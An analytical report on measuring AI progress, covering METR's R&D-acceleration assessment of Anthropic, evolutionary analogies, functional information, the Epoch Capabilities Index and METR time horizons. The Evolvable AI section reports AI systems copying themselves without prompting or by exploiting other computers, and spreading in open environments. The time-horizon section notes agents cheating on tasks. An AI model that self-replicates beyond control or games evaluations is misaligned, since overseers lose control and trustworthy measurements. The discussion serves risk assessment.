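A more far-reaching candidate is the use of AI models to develop the next generation of models. In a sense, this meets the information criterion, because what one generation can do affects how developers make the next. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

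Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

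| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives the wider range, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's team was not unanimous either. Some acceleration seems likely, but the evidence for a doubling is much weaker.

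METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If that means 80% of the extra speed, and the overall rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. If the overall rate is only 1.3 times the old one, the figure would be 1.06. However, the 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

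Other measures of AI's help give much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster coding may speed up research as a whole by much less, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and decide which experiments are worth doing.

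A doubling of speed would matter a great deal, but it would not necessarily be a transition, which would change what developers could eventually build. The index measures how fast models improve on existing kinds of test, and that rate could double without any such change. The strongest sign of a transition would be AI doing the central work of model development by itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR understands this has not happened, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could happen soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year.

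Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which readers would need to judge whether the change is likely to last. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

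METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, which makes the assessment more credible than a company's self-assessment. But METR did not test the unreleased models directly, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the most important steps.

### Comparing AI designs with evolving organisms

In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) makes the more general claim that AI designs change according to the same statistical laws as living things. Spiro collected 935 experiments from 161 publications in which researchers removed or altered one component of a model and measured the effect. Biologists do something similar when they disable a gene and measure how well the organism survives and reproduces.

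Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% made the model worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. The spread of effects resembles that in fruit flies by one measure and that in a virus by another. The share of improvements is higher than the 1% to 6% found in the organisms. Spiro attributes the difference to human researchers, who test changes they think might help.

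The match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Spiro did not have individual measurements for most of the organisms and reconstructed the distributions from published summaries. The 13% also depends on how the experiments were collected. None of the 140 experiments Spiro gathered by hand showed an improvement, but 15.3% of the rest, which a language model extracted, did. Spiro attributes this difference to the hand-collected experiments including only removals, but the group that produced the 13% also includes only removals. If all 140 belong to that group, about 17% of its other 428 removals were improvements, so the type of experiment can't explain the gap.

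Spiro also reports bursts of invention, including 16 new designs in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and 19 in 2021. To measure how uneven the yearly numbers are, Spiro divides their standard deviation by their average and gets 0.53. This is lower than the values for two bursts in the fossil record, 0.79 and 2.19, although Spiro places it between them. A steady climb from one new design in the first year to 13 in the thirteenth would also give about 0.53, so the number does not show that designs arrived in bursts.

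A more interesting finding, from Spiro, is that separate groups invented some components, including attention mechanisms, up to five times. This suggests that some designs are good solutions that researchers tend to reach from different starting points. It does not show which designs made new abilities possible, because the study counts designs and the effects of changing them, not what their successors could do.

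### Evolvable AI

Szathmáry himself has proposed that AI could bring about a major transition. *Evolvable AI* (2026), written with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, discusses AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems would copy themselves, the copies would inherit their features with some variation, and some variants would spread more than others. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says the team expects such systems may soon emerge. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, points to trends such as evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, and agents that deploy themselves. It suggests that evolvable AI could shift both the units and the substrates of evolution. The change of substrate would fit the information criterion, since computer files, rather than DNA, would carry the heritable information.

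The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy, as farmers choose which cattle to breed. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and whatever spreads best survives. AI systems could also evolve faster than most organisms. A language model might work out what it needs in order to spread, then find the code and add it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to the way bacteria pick up useful genes from unrelated bacteria.

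In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the cutting-edge techniques in the paper belong to the breeder scenario, because developers set the tests and control the copying. He calls this domestication and thinks the paper overstates how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders of complex AI systems have to judge them by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. It argues that regulators should act before the evidence is complete when the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

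That may well justify precautions, but it does not settle whether a transition has begun. Müller and colleagues agree that the copying in these experiments is not yet a result of evolution. To show that it had become one, researchers would need to find copies that passed on their differences over many generations, and variants that spread because of those differences. Even then, evolvable AI would not clearly meet Okasha's definition. A population of self-copying agents would be a new kind of evolving thing, but Okasha requires formerly independent units to combine into a larger one. A team of agents could meet that requirement only if its members had once reproduced independently and then lost the ability to reproduce outside the team.

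Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the warning into criteria inspectors could check. They would ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on its prompts, memories or code to them, and vary what it passes on. They would also look for pressures that favour some variants over others, and for access to the outside world through tools such as web browsers or cloud computers. These criteria apply to the whole system around a model, so the results could differ greatly between two systems that use the same model and get the same scores.

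### Recognising a transition while it happens

Biologists identify transitions by looking back at what followed. An AI evaluator would want to identify one early, and events at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that this is hard even with inside information. In August, the company said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this almost four months later.

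A threshold of this kind at least gives evaluators something to measure. The potential to gain new abilities is harder to measure, but an evaluator could test for it by taking two models with similar scores, only one of which has the structural change, and giving both the same further training. If the model with the change gained much more over a wide range of tasks, that would be evidence of a difference that the original scores did not reflect.

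*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method. The researchers gave small models extra training on a task they still performed no better than chance. The extra training made the ability appear in smaller models than usual, and the researchers could sometimes use the pattern to predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This would give evaluators some warning about the next generation or so of models, provided they already knew which task to test. It would have been little help in 2019 with GPT-2, which fed its own words back into its input, a feature whose full value took about five years to become clear.

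## Measuring function directly as information

Part counts, nesting depth and major transitions describe how a system is built, so an evaluator has to infer what it can do. In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed a more direct measure, based on the fraction of all possible configurations that can perform a chosen function, such as binding to a particular molecule. The smaller the fraction, the more information it takes to specify a configuration that works.

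Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, a paper Szostak co-wrote, extended the idea to other kinds of system. They define functional information as

*I*(*E*ₓ) = −log₂ *F*(*E*ₓ)

Here *x* is the chosen function and *E*ₓ is the degree of function, a numerical measure of how well a configuration performs *x*. *F*(*E*ₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well, and *I*(*E*ₓ) is the functional information in bits.

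Suppose a lock has ten switches, each of which can be up or down, so there are 1,024 possible settings. If only one setting opens the lock, *F* is 1/1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If four settings open it, the functional information is 8 bits, and if all of them do, it is zero. If no setting opens it, the functional information is undefined, however intricate the lock is.

### Messages, programs and RNA

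Hazen and colleagues' simplest example is a ten-letter message reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that about 1,000 sequences, such as "FIREONMAIN", would bring the fire department quickly. There are 26¹⁰ possible sequences, so the function needs about 37 bits (they give 36). If only one sequence worked, the function would need 47 bits, the maximum for a ten-letter sequence.

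They also used Avida, an artificial life platform in which the organisms are small computer programs. Among random programs roughly 100 instructions long, about one in 1,000 could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, which corresponds to about 10 bits. They then generated 10 million random programs of 300 instructions and counted how many times each performed a particular logical operation. The fraction of programs that reached a given count mostly fell smoothly as the count rose, but dropped suddenly after 48 and again after 58. These gaps appeared every time they repeated the experiment.

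Hazen and colleagues suggest that the programs use several distinct kinds of solution, each with its own maximum level of function. Above the maximum for a common kind, only rarer kinds remain, so the functional information jumps. The researchers do not know whether such jumps are a general feature of functional information or specific to Avida.

The most useful result comes from RNA strands that bind to GTP, a small molecule found in cells. Carothers and colleagues identified 11 distinct classes of these strands. Binding ten times as strongly took about 10 more bits of information, so strands that good were about 1,000 times rarer. Evaluators would very much like a similar figure for how much extra information an AI system needs for each improvement in performance.

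Random sampling can't provide such figures for rare abilities. In a sample of 10 million programs, the rarest result anyone can expect to see is about one in 10 million, or 23 bits. Specifying a single program of 300 instructions takes about 1,410 bits, so sampling covers only the easiest functions.

### Choosing the function and the configurations

Functional information depends on the choice of function. An enzyme that speeds up one reaction may have no functional information for most others. Likewise, a language model would have one value for translating Swahili and another for adding numbers, and each value would change with the level of accuracy required. An ability that nobody has thought of would not be measured.

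The result also depends on which configurations count as possible. If each of the lock's ten switches had three positions instead of two, there would be 59,049 settings. If only one setting still opened it, the function would need 15.8 bits instead of 10, although the lock would do the same job. But adding ten switches with no effect would not change the number of bits, because the fraction of settings that open the lock would stay the same. Hazen and colleagues similarly point out that once a message has given the fire's location in 22 letters, any letters after that make no difference.

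In AI, the same ability can need different amounts of information in different designs. If a new type of network makes a task easier to learn because a larger share of its parameter settings produce the right behaviour, the functional information for that task falls. Someone tracking this measure across designs could then mistake an important technical advance for a decline.

An evaluator could avoid this by counting possible answers instead of possible networks, since the set of answers does not depend on the model. But the rarity of a correct answer is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Copying out a random 100-digit number correctly takes 332 bits, while answering a yes-or-no question takes one bit, even if it is a famous unsolved problem.

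### A proposed law of increasing functional information

Hazen later worked with Wong, Cleland and other colleagues on *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), which proposes a law of nature based on functional information. Under the proposed law, a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply this to stars and minerals as well as living things, and "function" can mean as little as remaining stable. They think the approach also suits languages and computer code.

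Part of the law follows almost directly from the definition. When selection keeps the better performers, the degree of function rises, and no more configurations can reach a higher level than reach a lower one. If chemists repeatedly select the RNA strands that bind best, functional information for binding should rise. The more ambitious claim is that this process explains why so much of the universe has become more complex.

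In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), the geneticist Michael Lynch rejects that claim. He finds no evidence that natural selection relentlessly increases the complexity of organisms, and plenty of evidence against it. *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), a blog post with long extracts from the paper, gives some of his examples. Many parasites have evolved simpler genomes. Ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, are more complex in eukaryotic cells than in bacteria, but they don't make proteins any faster or more accurately. Lynch attributes much of the extra complexity to small populations, in which selection is too weak to remove burdensome additions. He also complains that Wong and colleagues provide no useful definitions of function and information, and no method or data to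 support their law.

The parasites are good evidence against a general trend towards complexity, but they may be compatible with the formula. A tapeworm has lost its digestive system, yet very few possible worms could live so well inside a host, so its functional information for living there might have risen as its anatomy became simpler. But defending the law this way makes it much less interesting, because functional information would no longer track complexity in the usual sense. Defenders could also keep choosing functions until they found one for which functional information had increased.

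Root-Bernstein made related objections in a letter. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that the law allows simple things to remain common. Some systems, such as atoms and minerals, seem to have a limit on how complex they can become. Bacteria look simple individually, but most single-celled organisms live in groups that share nutrients and divide tasks. The reply also states that the functional information of life on Earth "has clearly increased with time".

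That is a confident statement about a quantity nobody has calculated. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), Hazen accepts that functional information is impossible to calculate for most physical objects, even a single living cell. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose motions are too complicated to calculate exactly, though scientists understand them well enough to steer spacecraft through it. The comparison would be more persuasive if anyone had produced a rough figure, with a known margin of error, for even one cell.

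Sara Walker, who helped develop a rival theory of complexity, doubts that anyone could test the law objectively in a laboratory. Wong and colleagues do suggest a test on Saturn's moon Titan. They think selection might favour graphene, a form of carbon, because it could store hydrogen that later helps replenish the methane in Titan's atmosphere. But this prediction does not depend on calculating functional information, so finding graphene there would do little to support the measure.

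In *Complexity Measures*, a set of notes begun in 1999 and last updated in 2025, the statistician Cosma Shalizi complains more broadly that researchers keep proposing measures that nobody can compute for anything of interest and that almost never relate to any other variable. The RNA work is a partial exception, since it connects functional information to binding strength. The general law has no comparable result yet. Hazen and Wong have continued to promote it, most recently in a popular book, *Time's Second Arrow*, which their institution, Carnegie Science, announced in early 2026.

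Even if the law is right, it would not show that AI models become more capable in general. If developers keep whichever models score best on a benchmark, functional information for scoring well on that benchmark should rise. But scores can rise without much improvement in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, as the experiments on contaminated training data showed.

### The volume of good parameter settings

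For a neural network, a configuration could be a setting of all the parameters. Functional information would then depend on the fraction of settings that reach a given performance, such as 80% on a set of mathematics problems. Because parameters vary almost continuously, this fraction is the volume of settings that perform well enough divided by the volume of all allowed settings.

Researchers already study such volumes, mainly to understand why networks generalise to new data and how far developers can compress them. The connection to functional information is an inference from the formulas, which have the same form, and the researchers do not present their results that way.

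Suppose a network has only two parameters, and its loss (its error) rises with the square of the distance from the best setting. The settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum form a disc with an area proportional to *ε*. If only one parameter affects the loss, the good settings form a strip with a width proportional to √*ε*. Making the tolerance *ε* 100 times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 100, which adds 6.6 bits, but shrinks the strip by a factor of only 10, which adds 3.3 bits.

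For a network with many parameters, the volume *V* of the good region around a minimum follows the relation

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* *ε*^*λ* (−log *ε*)^(*m*−1)

when *ε* is small. Here *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number with a minor effect. The exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. If *m* = 1, then

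*I*(*ε*) ≈ *λ* log₂(1/*ε*) + constant

so each halving of the tolerance adds *λ* bits. If every parameter mattered independently, *λ* would be half the number of parameters. It is lower in practice because many changes to a network's parameters hardly affect what it does.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) interpret almost the same quantity as the length of a message that specifies a network to within a given tolerance. If this interpretation is right, networks with a higher *λ* should be harder to compress. They tested this on the Pythia models by restricting each parameter to a small number of allowed values and finding how few values they could use before the loss rose by 0.5. For models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated *λ* over much of training (*R*² = 0.98).

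This is encouraging evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of fairly large models. But the straight lines leave out some stages of training, and *λ* and the number of values needed both tend to rise as training continues, so some correlation between them is unsurprising. The theory also describes very small increases in loss, and 0.5 is not small, although the team found similar results with other thresholds. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

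Even a perfect estimate of *λ* would not measure capability. It is the number of extra bits needed for each halving of the tolerance around one particular solution, not the total needed to reach that solution. A higher value is not necessarily better either. Urdshals and colleagues point out that a network can reach the same loss by memorising its training data, which uses a large share of its weights, or by finding a general rule, which uses fewer. According to *Patterning* (2026), when two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower *λ*.

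### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure the volume itself. They used Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million parameters, and asked how likely it would be to appear by chance if someone drew random parameters from the distribution that developers use to set them before training. A network counted as a match if its predictions differed from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

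They estimate the chance at about one in 10^360,000,000. By the functional information formula, that is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. Computers usually store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer, so this is not the shortest possible description of the network.

The figure may be too high partly because of how Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume. Starting from the trained network, they moved its parameters in random directions and recorded how far they could go before its behaviour changed too much. The simplest version of this method almost always gives a volume millions of orders of magnitude too small, because a few rare directions extend much further than the rest and contribute most of the volume. They improved the estimate by sampling more often from directions likely to extend a long way, but they do not know how close it is to the true volume. They also looked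 only at the region around one trained network. Other regions may contain networks that behave the same way, and including them would lower the number of bits further.

The choice of tolerance matters much less. In their tests, the volume shrank about as fast as it would if every parameter mattered independently, so each halving of the tolerance would add about 15.5 million bits, or about 1% of the total.

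### Adding functions together

To measure how much a model can do in general, an evaluator would need to combine many functions, and adding their bits is usually wrong. Suppose there are 2³⁰ possible configurations, or about a billion. Function A and function B each work in 2²⁰ of them, so each needs 10 bits. The total depends on how many configurations can do both:

| Configurations that do both | Bits needed for both | Relation between the functions |
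|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 10 | The same configurations do both |
| 32,768 | 15 | They overlap |
| 1,024 | 20 | They are independent |
| 1 | 30 | They conflict |
| 0 | Undefined | They are incompatible |

Adding the bits for each function gives the correct total only when the functions are independent. Wong and colleagues instead use the fraction of configurations that can perform all of the functions together, which handles overlap better than a simple count does. If nearly every network that can write Python can also write JavaScript, including JavaScript adds almost no bits, and nobody has to decide whether to count the two as one ability or two.

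The difficulty is that the evaluator needs to know how all the functions overlap at once, and knowing how each pair overlaps isn't enough. For example, two switches can meet three conditions: the first is up, the second is up, and both are in the same position. Each condition holds in half of the four settings, so each needs one bit, and any two together need two bits. All three also need only two bits, because the third condition always holds when the other two do. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) has the same difficulty even for a simulated primitive cell with just two functions, metabolism and replication. A full analysis would require knowing how well every possible configuration performs each function.

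A total of this kind also gives the most bits to the rarest combinations of abilities, whether or not they are useful. Two abilities that conflict would count for more than two that support each other, even if nobody had a reason to want both in the same model.

Another option is to combine the functions into one score before calculating the information. Hazen and colleagues considered three ways to score their Avida programs: how many times a program performed one task, how many times it performed any task, and how many different tasks it could perform. A program that only added numbers, but did so 50 times, could do well on the first two scores and badly on the third. An evaluator of AI models would face the same choice, and converting the chosen score into bits would not help decide whether it was the right one. Capability scales fitted to test scores also combine many results, but they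 do not require estimating a fraction of all possible networks.

Scherlis and Belrose's measure doesn't need a list of functions, because it covers everything a network does on a sample of data. But it counts mistakes and useless behaviour as well as abilities. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image-recognition network normally and another to perform well on its training images but badly on certain others. By the end of training, the second network occupied a smaller volume, so it contained more information by this measure, even though it was worse at recognising new images.

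They suggest, more speculatively, measuring the volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems, to see how difficult those problems are for a model. That would be closer to the functional information of a single ability, as long as a network counted as a match for solving the problems rather than for merely giving the same answers as the original.

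## Inferring one general capability from many test scores

Evaluators now use statistical methods that treat capability as a latent trait, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that would explain a pattern of results on many tests. These methods don't examine the inside of the system, so evaluators don't have to survey all the networks a model could have been.

This method has advantages over the biological approaches. A test result depends only on what a system does, so an evaluator can put a bare language model, a model with a web browser and a team of agents on the same scale without deciding what counts as a part or a level. Most of the data already exist. Evaluators can also find out if the method is wrong, because a number that summarises a model well should predict the model's scores on tests that weren't used to calculate it. The closest parallel in biology is probably Tenaillon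 and colleagues' estimate of the number of traits in a virus.

### Item response theory

Suppose one student scores 80% on an easy exam and another scores 60% on a hard one. The percentages alone don't reveal which student knows more. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describe a version that researchers have adopted for AI. In slightly different notation, the probability of a correct answer is

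*P* = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *d*))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The logistic function, *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. It gives 12% when *x* is −2, 27% when *x* is −1, 50% when *x* is 0, 73% when *x* is 1 and 88% when *x* is 2. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty of a question therefore has an even chance of answering it correctly. If *a* is zero, everyone has an even chance, so the answers contain no information about ability.

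To judge people's abilities from their answers, we seem to need to know how hard the questions are, but we judge that by whether able people get them wrong. Neither is known at the start. Statisticians solve this by estimating all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values whose predicted probabilities best match the actual answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies a similar model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in work that Google DeepMind funded. Their equation is

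score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The left side is the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, between 0% and 100%. C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α_b, depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. A wide mix of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope.

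Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and two models score 88% and 27% on it. The logistic function gives 88% at 2 and 27% at −1, so the first model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 1 unit below. The models are about 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

The same reasoning can link models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. In this example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

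| Model | Score on benchmark A | Score on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | Not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | Not tested | 73% |

On benchmark A, the middle model is 3 units above the old one. On benchmark B, the new model is 3 units above the middle one, so it is 6 units above the old one. The middle model is 2 units above the difficulty of A and 2 units below that of B, so B is 4 units harder than A. The equation predicts that the new model would score over 99% on A and that the old one would score under 1% on B, so neither benchmark alone could have measured the 6-unit gap. Running the two missing tests would check these predictions.

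In practice the slopes are unknown too, so one connecting model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The benchmarks range from WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading, to FrontierMath. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests and others from outside sources, including developers' reports. These counts are from late 2025, and Epoch has continued to add models and benchmarks.

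The equation's predictions depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would therefore leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Someone has to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its units, as with temperature scales. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

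Slopes look much smaller on this scale because its units are smaller. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. According to the equation, a model at that level should score about 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress on ARC-AGI.

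Epoch recently switched to a Bayesian method of fitting the model. Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of values that best matched the scores. The new method calculates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Its main benefit is that Epoch can now say how sure it is about a ranking. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. But these probabilities are only as reliable as the equation and benchmarks used to calculate them, and they don't account for the possibility that all the benchmarks leave out something important.

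### Limits of the index

In its FAQ, Epoch AI describes the absolute values of its index as "meaningless by themselves", since only comparisons between models matter. For instance, the difference between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch also says that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, although other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

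The scores are provisional. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can slightly change another model's score. Lee gives Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the November newsletter gives it 169. A difference of two or three points between rival models may therefore mean very little.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really a single number, and say they treated it as one for simplicity. Their equation still predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Epoch warns that a highly specialised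 model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field, and it now publishes separate scores for areas such as mathematics and software engineering.

The index is also less precise for tests that are far too easy or far too hard. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 50.5% corresponds to 0.02 units of capability, but a rise from 99% to 99.5% corresponds to 0.7. When scores are near the ceiling, a few flawed questions can therefore change the capability estimate as much as a substantial improvement in the model would. If 16% of a benchmark's questions are impossible, roughly the share OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified, a model that has mastered all the others will score 84%, which places it only 1.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Unless the evaluator corrects for this lower ceiling, models that reach it will appear to have stopped improving. Scores near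 zero can make a benchmark seem harder than it is. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet.

Combining benchmarks corrects for differences in difficulty, but not for training aimed at the tests. Epoch accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and cites some evidence that developers of open models do so more aggressively. A model's other results will limit the effect of one inflated score, but if developers inflate scores on most benchmarks at once, the index will rise with no sign of a problem in the fit.

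### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closer than an index in arbitrary points to showing whether a model could do a day's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.) introduced the measure and found that OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 110 minutes.

METR first times people on the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. When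 METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses experts' estimates or the times its own testers took.

The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated or ran out of tokens, and correct the scores where necessary. They then fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which has the form

*P* = *σ*(*β*(ln *T* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *β* is the steepness of the curve, and *T* is the time horizon. This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty. When *t* equals *T*, the term in brackets is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success, so METR can read the horizon off the fitted curve.

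When *β* is 1, this is the same curve as in the chess-style model, which treats longer tasks as stronger opponents. METR also reports an 80% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes with a *β* of 1 and seven and a half minutes with a *β* of 0.5.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the horizons at different success rates are not independent. METR (2026) pointed out that an agent can improve on very hard tasks and get a lower 80% horizon as a result. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, whether or not the agent fails them.

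The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A colleague who knew the code might need much less.

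METR counts only tasks that people couldn't easily split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. This rule keeps the measure close to depth, although a longer task may still be harder for other reasons.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The new mix of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214, and cut that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so any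 estimate depends substantially on which tasks METR includes.

The estimates for the strongest models soon became very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly all the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls to 50%. The choice of analysis also matters more for these models. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

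METR published results from a new set of tasks on November 20. The set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, though they still do worse than people on some tasks that require judgement.

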